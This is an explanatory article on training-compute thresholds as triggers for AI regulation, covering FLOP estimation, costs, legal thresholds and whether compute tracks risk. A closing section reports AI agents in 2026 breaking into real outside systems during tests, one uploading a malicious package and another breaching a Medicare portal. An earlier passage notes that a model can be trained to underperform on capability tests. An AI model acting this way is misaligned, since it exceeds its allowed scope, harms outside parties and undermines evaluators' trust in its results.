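# Training-compute thresholds as triggers for AI regulation

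## Training compute and how a legal threshold works

A training-compute threshold is a rule in AI law that imposes duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model exceeds a fixed amount. The European Union's AI Act sets that amount at 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets it at 10^26, ten times higher. Depending on the law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents.

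President Biden's executive order on AI brought training-compute thresholds into US rules in October 2023, and the EU's version entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what damage it might cause, but both are hard to measure, so they use the number of operations in training as a proxy.

### What the number counts

A language model is a large network of numerical values, called parameters, that are set during a training run. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Almost all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers that have a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number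 of FLOPs in the run.

FLOP, the total number of operations, is easily confused with FLOP/s (often written FLOPS), the number of operations per second that chip makers advertise. Legal thresholds for training compute use the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100 chip running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 US order also set a reporting duty based on speed, but it applied to possession of computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, regardless of the models trained on them.

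For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four.

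Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one, so the model exceeds only the EU threshold.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a small model trained on enough data can use more compute than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and another with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The approximation holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of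 their parameters on each token, and for those N should be the number of active parameters.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission accepts any method, as long as the developer's best judgement is that the estimate is within 30 percent of the true figure. A 30 percent margin puts Llama 3.1 405B between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. For a model estimated at 9 × 10^25, the range would include the American threshold. It is harder for an outsider to check a reported figure than for the developer to estimate it.

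### Which stages of training count

Developers train a modern model in stages, and the total compute depends on which stages a law counts. The first, pre-training, is the long run over trillions of tokens described above. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of selected examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

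Inference is the use of the model to produce outputs. The parameters stay fixed and there is no backward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations instead of 6N. A model must therefore process three times as many tokens as it was trained on before inference has used as much computation as training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means about 47 trillion tokens. A popular product can process a great many tokens. Copenhagen Economics (2026), a consultancy, notes that inference takes little computation per task but recurs, so the cumulative need can be large. Legal thresholds count only the computation that went into making the model.

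Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should count only pre-training compute. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, often at different companies, and recounting each time would be a heavy burden for little gain in accuracy. But they also observed that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

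The EU's Act instead refers to cumulative training compute, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model writes). Newer methods have since strengthened the case for this wider count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes how the stages have become harder to separate. Models "reason" at length during inference, generate training data for other models, and learn from their own attempts, which takes a lot of inference-style computation before any parameter changes. The study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates unless there is a clear reason to exclude some of it.

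Under the Commission's guidelines, which define training compute broadly, a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100. The guidelines exclude safety testing and failed experiments that only taught the staff something. They also exclude the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Two models of similar ability can therefore have quite different legal totals, depending on how their developers made them.

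### What 10^25 and 10^26 cost

In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed NVIDIA's H100 chip, calculations in a fast 8-bit number format, 40 percent of peak speed and a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million, and 10^25 operations take a tenth of each. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would take about ten weeks for the larger run and about one week for the smaller. Clark then added 50 percent for bugs and failed hardware, which raised the estimates to roughly $104 million and $10.4 million.

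In May 2026, AI Tech Connect, a trade website, put H100 rental at $2.00 to $3.50 an hour. Spheron, a cloud vendor, also in 2026, listed competitors' on-demand prices for the newer B200 chip at between about $5 and $8 an hour. The table sets these beside Clark's figures, without his allowance for failures. The H100 row for 2026 uses the Commission's more cautious assumptions of a slower 16-bit format running at 50 percent of peak. The B200 rows assume a peak of about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and use 40 percent of that peak, as Clark does.

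| Estimate | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost of 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2024: H100, bulk price | 35 million | $69 million | $7 million |
| 2026: H100, on demand | 56 million | $112–197 million | $11–20 million |
| 2026: B200, on demand | 15 million | $77–123 million | $8–12 million |
| 2026: B200, three-year contract ($2.65–3.50 an hour) | 15 million | $41–54 million | $4–5 million |

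The last row is the fairest comparison with Clark's figures, because companies that train at this scale don't pay list prices. It suggests that the cost of reaching either threshold has fallen by a quarter to two-fifths in about two years, though the 2026 prices are poorly sourced and the result could be off by a factor of about two. All the figures cover only the final training run and exclude salaries, data and earlier experiments.

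The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore pays less to perform 10^25 operations, but all of them still count toward the threshold.

### Quantity, level and consequence

Any trigger rule has three parts: a quantity to measure, a level of that quantity, and a legal consequence for whoever exceeds it. This structure is much older than AI law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, the quantity is a platform's average monthly users in the Union, the level is 45 million, and the consequence is a duty to assess the platform's systemic risks. In the AI Act, the quantity is cumulative training compute, the level is 10^25 FLOP, and the consequence is a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Lawmakers can also combine quantities. California reserves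 its heaviest duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Heim and Koessler treat the choice of metric, threshold and requirement as separate but interdependent questions, and separating them makes much of the argument about compute thresholds easier to follow. Someone who thinks 10^25 operations is too low is objecting to the threshold. Changing the threshold would not answer the objection that operations do not measure danger, because that objection is to the metric.

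A threshold can catch a harmless model (a false positive), which wastes the developer's money and the regulator's attention, or miss a dangerous one (a false negative), so that the duties don't apply where they are most needed. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold and below the American one, so it is a false positive in the EU if it poses no large-scale risk and a false negative in the US if it does. Clark expected false positives in Europe. Far more companies had spent $10 million on a training run than $100 million, and he predicted that the EU would regulate many more of them than it had anticipated.

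False positives are easiest to see at the lower threshold that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It takes training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech could meet both criteria. Under the guidelines, though, a model that can do only one narrow task is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify.

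The 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The general threshold would have missed almost all such models, and a specialised model may be dangerous in its own field even at a modest size.

The general threshold now misses some leading models as well. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that reliance on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. The totals include reinforcement learning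 and other post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, so a narrow way of counting does not explain why they are low. The strongest Claude models may still exceed the threshold, since McCandlish's statement covered only "most" of them. Other laboratories generally keep their totals secret, so outsiders cannot tell how common it is for leading models to fall below the threshold.

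A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the opposite. Only a better measure, or a second test after the first, can reduce both errors at once. How serious each error is depends on what the threshold triggers. A false positive is a nuisance if it leads to a notification, but it could make a product fail if it leads to a ban on release. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties and that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

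### The main thresholds in law

The European threshold has been enforceable with fines since August 2026. California's law took effect at the start of that year, as Maginative reported in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. New York and Illinois have since also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). President Trump revoked the US federal order on his first day back in office.

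| Threshold (FLOP) | Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | European Union (AI Act) | In application since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| 10^23 | European Union (Commission guidelines) | Current, but not binding |
| 10^26 | California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 |
| 10^26 | New York and Illinois | Enacted |
| 10^26 | South Korea (AI Basic Act) | In force since January 2026 |
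| 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | United States (Executive Order 14110) | Revoked in January 2025 |

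## The argument for using training compute as a trigger

Compute thresholds grew out of a few 2023 proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models. The proposals were meant to address dangerous abilities, but regulation needed a trigger that a government could identify before a model existed and check afterwards.

### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023, Shavit asked in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* how a government could enforce rules on large training runs, and how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind.) Under his scheme, chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's parameters, developers would keep records that let them prove what they had trained, and governments would track the supply of specialised chips so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Models and data would stay confidential.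 Shavit focused on compute because large training runs need so much of it that they are hard to hide, and he did not use it to measure danger.

Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, though it would have to change over time. He preferred testing what a model could do, which he thought would be harder but more accurate.

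In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the fullest proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper called for safety standards, reports to regulators and enforcement powers. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. US state laws later defined a frontier model by compute instead. The paper gave three reasons for treating these models differently: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and they cannot easily stop its abilities from spreading.

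A regulator cannot apply a definition like that to a model that does not exist yet. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, noted a further problem with definitions based on risk, which would in time cover models far behind the state of the art. Compute was a workable substitute, and Heim and Koessler list the July paper among the few early works that suggested compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, the head of the research lab at the language-model company Cohere, co-authored that paper and a year later wrote a leading critique of such thresholds.

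### Heim and Koessler's comparison

Heim and Koessler set out the case in 2024, after the US order and the EU's Act had adopted thresholds. They argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for selecting models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it has six useful features: it correlates with risk, it is easy to count, it is hard to reduce without making the model worse, developers know it in advance, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with cost. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, makes a very similar six-point case.

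Heim and Koessler graded eleven possible metrics on these features. The table gives their grades for five.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of avoidance | Available before training | Verifiable by outsiders | Correlation with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
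| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

The grades are the authors' first-pass judgements, not measurements. Compute has the best grade, or ties for it, in every column except correlation with risk, where capability evaluations and risk estimates both do better. By these grades, compute leads mainly because it is convenient to administer.

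### Compute, capability and risk

Training compute correlates with risk through several steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting unseen text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler accept that each step is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

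Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that training compute is good enough even for that. She argues that a count of operations is not a meaningful measure of risk, because better data, training methods and architectures can all substitute for compute, and techniques applied after training add ability that the total does not reflect. The laws she examined also left the counting rules vague. She argues that a fixed threshold is not a sensible response either, because researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can show why the number should be 10^25 or 10^26. She proposes instead a moving threshold that would select the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models on an index of several measures.

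One of her examples is that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6ND formula, Llama-3 8B still used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute, so it remains a counterexample.

Heim and Koessler answer that for a given architecture and training method, more compute still produces a better model, and that methods improve gradually across the whole field. A threshold only has to separate the few leading models from the many far behind. Transformer's late-2024 newsletter article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description at the time, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude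 models makes the claim much harder to defend for the 10^26 threshold.

Computation spent after training weakens the correlation further. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a developer could run a model trained below the threshold for longer on each task until it matched one trained above it. The gains level off, however, and a model of GPT-4's ability might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. Counting inference toward the threshold would cause a different problem, because a model's legal status would then depend on how people used it.

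Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) disputes the last step, from capability to risk. The harm a model can do also depends on its training data, its safety training and the setting in which people use it. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Heim and Koessler largely agree, and would leave discrimination, privacy and copyright to rules that don't depend on a model's compute. They defend the threshold only for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

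The claim that a compute threshold is hard to evade depends on the same correlation. A developer who uses less training compute to escape regulation should end up with a weaker model, whereas a developer can evade a dangerous-capability test by training the model to underperform on it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute. Where these methods work well, a developer can stay below the threshold and lose little capability.

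### Counting the operations

Hooker concedes that a count of operations has advantages. It is the same whatever hardware the developer uses, unlike a count of chips. It also does not go out of date the way benchmarks do, though its meaning can change.

She objects that regulators had not explained how to count training compute. Some models route each input to a few of many "expert" sub-networks, and it was unclear whether the compute for all the experts counted. It was also unclear how to count compute when several separately trained models work together, or when one company continues to train another's model. This was a good objection in 2024, but regulators can fix the problem by writing better rules, and Cohere itself said that the problem of expert models was not insurmountable. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled much of what counts in the EU.

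Small errors in estimating compute also matter less than they might seem to. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the Commission's 30 percent margin of error equals a little over two months of growth. An error of that size can still put a company on the wrong side of the threshold if its estimate is close.

Even an accurate count of training compute can be an unfair basis for comparing models. Code and biology models usually need less compute than general language models, and multilingual models need more for every language they add. A single threshold therefore places a greater burden on developers who serve many languages. This objection is sound, although Cohere has an interest in it as one of those developers.

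### Knowing the total in advance

Developers plan large training runs carefully because a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Before training starts, they can estimate the total compute from the model's design and the amount of data. Duties triggered by compute can therefore apply during training, when, for example, a thief might try to copy the model. Regulators can't use capability evaluations until there is a model to test, or user counts until there is a product on the market.

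Hooker objects that knowing a model's training compute early does not tell anyone much about the model. The scaling laws that relate compute to performance reliably predict only loss. Performance on real tasks is more erratic, and researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. Some tasks are exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

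Supporters of thresholds draw the opposite conclusion from the same unpredictability. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, they argue, regulators should watch the largest runs most closely. This is a good reason to examine models larger than any already tested, but it does not justify any particular threshold for long. Once many models have passed a given level without showing the feared abilities, little reason for caution remains at that level. Transformer accepts this and would raise the threshold whenever a new generation of models proved harmless.

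### Checking from outside

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement with the most support, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds of any kind. Training compute is relatively easy to verify, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model or its data. Checking a claim about capabilities requires access to the model and the skill to test it. Hooker grants that cloud providers could infer training compute, since a few of them run most machine-learning work.

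But a provider can only report on its own machines, and when a developer owns its data centres, there is no separate provider to report on it. Hooker adds that training spread across hardware with many owners may be impossible to trace. The EU's broad definition makes checking harder still, because it counts compute used to generate synthetic data but not compute used to answer customers' questions, and the two can look much alike.

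Transformer replies that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. The risk of being caught may well deter fraud, but it does not help a regulator who has an honest but uncertain estimate and no records to check it against. Heim and Koessler write mostly about what outside verification could achieve, and Shavit's scheme shows how elaborate it might need to be.

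### Cost and the burden on small developers

The argument from cost is the one most likely to appeal to people who dislike regulation. Without a cheap way to narrow the search, a government that wants to find models with dangerous abilities must require expensive tests of every new model. Transformer argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that plainly pose no such risk, and that the largest companies could afford them but many startups could not. A compute threshold exempts most developers before anyone runs a test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms make them.

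A fixed threshold loses this advantage as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million today will cost $7 million in about seven years. In mid-2024 they could name only four models at or above 10^25 FLOP, relying on compute estimates for three of them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP is 81. One large company may train dozens of these models, so the number of regulated companies should grow more slowly.

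Raising the threshold would keep small developers outside the rules, but it would make it harder to catch dangerous models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a regulator would have to lower a 10^26 threshold to about 6 × 10^24 over three years to keep it at the same level of capability. Keeping it at the same training cost would require raising it to about 2.7 × 10^26, which is more than forty times as high.

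### What would defeat the argument

The claims about counting, timing, verification and cost concern administration, and would hold even if compute had nothing to do with danger. They cannot justify a threshold by themselves, because measuring something irrelevant is pointless, however easy it is. But they do mean that a weaker correlation between compute and danger can be enough, especially where the duties are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) observes that a mistake over who must register only creates extra paperwork for some company.

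In a survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues in autumn 2024, the statement that some thresholds should use training compute scored only 0.28 and produced more disagreement than any other. Using compute to identify models for further scrutiny scored higher, at 0.68. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against that use (−0.17), while the other respondents favoured it (0.79).

Heim and Koessler's conclusion would fail if dangerous abilities regularly appeared first in models below any threshold high enough to spare small developers. Small models catching up later would not be enough to refute it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, another newsletter article, notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months, but regulators would have had that time to study the larger model. Anthropic's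 disclosure is the clearest sign so far that dangerous abilities now appear first in some models below a 10^26 threshold, though a lower threshold might still catch them.

Cheap and reliable capability evaluations would also undermine the case for a compute trigger, because developers could test every model and regulators would not need to use compute to decide which ones to test.

A metric that describes the developer, such as its revenue or total research spending, could be just as convenient as compute. Heim and Koessler did not grade any metrics of this kind. All eleven that they graded describe a model, its use or its effects. A company knows its revenue and research spending before it trains a model, and auditors already check many of these figures, so compute's good grades do not show that it would score higher than developer metrics.

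## Whether training compute tracks risk

The risk from an AI model combines how likely it is to contribute to harm with how severe that harm would be. Its capability is only what it can do. Two copies of the same model have the same capabilities and training compute, but a copy that anyone can download and modify is riskier than one that a company runs behind filters for vetted customers.

### What lies between capability and harm

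Biology illustrates the gap between training compute and risk, because many steps separate a design on a screen from an outbreak. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Candace S.Y. (2026) argues that risk depends on what the AI can do, but also on users' expertise and intent, their access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards in place. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, proposes tighter access to the riskier tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), because the same tool can serve opposite purposes. Its example is software that predicts how deadly or contagious a new virus is, which helps vaccine developers but could also help someone design a worse variant.

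Society has its own defences. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, although the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* warns that a buyer may split an order between several companies to avoid detection.

Developers can also extend what a model does by connecting it to tools, which adds nothing to its training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, examines general-purpose agents that use specialised biological software in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how well seven leading agents choose and work with such software. An agent and a biology model may together do what neither could alone, and neither one's training compute measures this combined ability. Risk also depends on how widely a model is deployed,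 since more users means more chances for misuse.

A biological attack requires several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, count seven, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven easier. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

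P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

As an illustration, if each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. If a model raises four of the steps to 75 percent, the total rises to about 4 percent, five times as high. But an attacker who cannot obtain the materials has almost no chance of completing that step, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds stays close to zero however capable the model is. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings for ESM3 are subjective, and nobody has measured the real probabilities.

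### The two steps from compute to risk

The case for a compute threshold is that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

Capability rises fairly reliably with training compute among models of the same kind. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, trained ESM3 at three sizes. The larger versions had lower loss, and after further tuning they were better at the hardest design problems. Compute is much less informative for comparing different kinds of model. A protein model and a chatbot trained with the same compute have few abilities in common, so regulators cannot use compute to rank them by danger.

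The second step holds only if everything else stays the same, but safeguards differ between models. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI examined 1,196 models relevant to biology, including leading general-purpose language models. It found documented safeguards for 95 percent of those leading language models and 1.4 percent of the other models, but did not assess whether the safeguards worked. Even so, the models with the most compute are generally both the most capable, which raises their risk, and the best guarded, which lowers it.

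### The threshold for biological models

The best test of the inference from compute to risk is the 2023 US order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold is probably lower than the general one because biology models are much smaller than language models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred such models and found that the largest had used about 6 × 10^23 operations. The order covered only that one, but more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The compute used for such models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have crossed it quickly. The threshold therefore seems to have been set near the compute of the largest existing models, rather than at a level where biologists had found danger.

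The table compares some well-known models with the threshold. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the estimate for RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures. The figures for ESM3 come from its developers. The figure for Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, comes from applying the 6ND formula to the roughly 9 trillion base pairs of training data reported in *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

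| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | 270 times lower | Free download |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | at most 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times lower | Free download |
| ESM3, 7.7 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^22 | 4 times lower | Through the developer |
| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion parameters | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times higher | Free download |
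| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times higher | Through the developer |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | about 2 × 10^24 | 20 times higher | Free download |

xTrimoPGLM is a protein model that researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained in the first half of 2023, before the order existed. Only the largest ESM3 model crossed the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues attribute its total of 1.07 × 10^24 to the smallest version, but the developers' own table contradicts them. The difference matters because the smallest version is the one whose weights EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announced for open release. The company offers the two larger versions only through its own service, with safety filtering. The threshold therefore selected the version that was hardest to misuse and exempted the one that anybody could copy, although the developers had removed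 some dangerous sequences from the open version's training data.

Moulange and colleagues argued soon after the order that compute rules were impractical for biological tools. Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on eight chips and cost about $10,000. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a lot of ordinary academic research, much of it harmless.

The order's wording caused a second problem. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a definition based on the share of biological data is easy to manipulate. A developer could add enough other text to make the biological data a minority, which would raise the threshold from 10^23 to 10^26 operations. Epoch AI found that Galactica, a language model for science, was in roughly this position. It used more than 10^23 operations and was trained partly on protein databases, but mostly on text.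 Epoch AI estimated that a model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on every known protein sequence and still not count as primarily biological.

Compute would have been a flawed metric even with a better definition. In its later survey, Epoch AI judged that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse. For example, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect human cells out of its training data, which made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Its training compute was about twenty times the old threshold, yet a much smaller model trained on those viruses might be more useful to an attacker. Someone with the weights can also undo this protection at little cost by fine-tuning the model on the missing data.

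RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading AI biology tools by what they can do. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 raised high concern about misuse and another 15 needed case-by-case assessment. Only a handful of biology models are known to have used more than 10^23 operations in training, so most of the 13 probably used fewer. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing directly for dangerous capabilities, starting with any that could help create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic.

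These ratings are expert judgements too, and the threshold matched them poorly. Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to use a biological design tool to cause harm, so neither the ratings nor the threshold can be checked against actual harm. Peppin and colleagues doubt that current tools add much to real-world risk. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls it an open question how well compute indicates these tools' capability and risk.

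President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 ended the test early by removing the reporting duty, just as developers were beginning to build genome models above the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues say the EU's rules do not fill the gap, because the Commission's guidelines cover models that generate human language or images, and ESM3 generates proteins.

### Small image models and large language models

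People with no scientific expertise can do serious harm with a small image generator. Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, came with a filter against sexual images. Moulange and colleagues report that a user could disable it by deleting one line of code, and then make pornographic images or deepfakes of real people. According to the model's documentation, the first version took about 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. Even at the chip's peak speed, that is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. More compute might make the pictures more convincing, but the abuse depends mainly on open access and a removable filter.

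The opposite case, a large model that does little harm, is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the model would have done without its safeguards. It is easier to see that risk depends on how a model is used. Cohere contrasts a language model that searches a historical database with a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes, where a mistake could injure someone. Both could have the same training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that models' effects on the public vary immensely because developers release them in very different ways, from fully open to fully closed.

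### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 four of the largest developers disclosed cases in which their systems had caused trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

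Meta and Google confirmed that their AI models hacked other companies during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

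These models are hard to place relative to the thresholds because developers rarely publish their training totals. All of them are probably above 10^25, which Meta had already passed with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Whether they exceed 10^26 is much less certain. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it, though Mythos 5 could be an exception. Sam McCandlish remarked that the threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, which implies that at least one model involved in an incident was below 10^26.

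One such case shows that models below 10^26 can cause incidents of this kind, but not how often they do. Comparing rates would require knowing how many hours models of each size had worked as agents, with what permissions, and how carefully anyone had checked their actions. The disclosures come from a few companies that test their most capable models for hacking ability and have staff to study the logs. A small developer might never notice a similar incident, so the shortage of reports about small models is weak evidence that they are safe.

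The incidents are better evidence about the second step of the inference. The Claude models needed real hacking ability to break into outside systems, so capability was necessary. But the same models, with the same training compute, could not have reached those systems if Anthropic had configured the test correctly. The harm so far appears to have been limited, so it is unclear whether more compute would make such incidents more severe.

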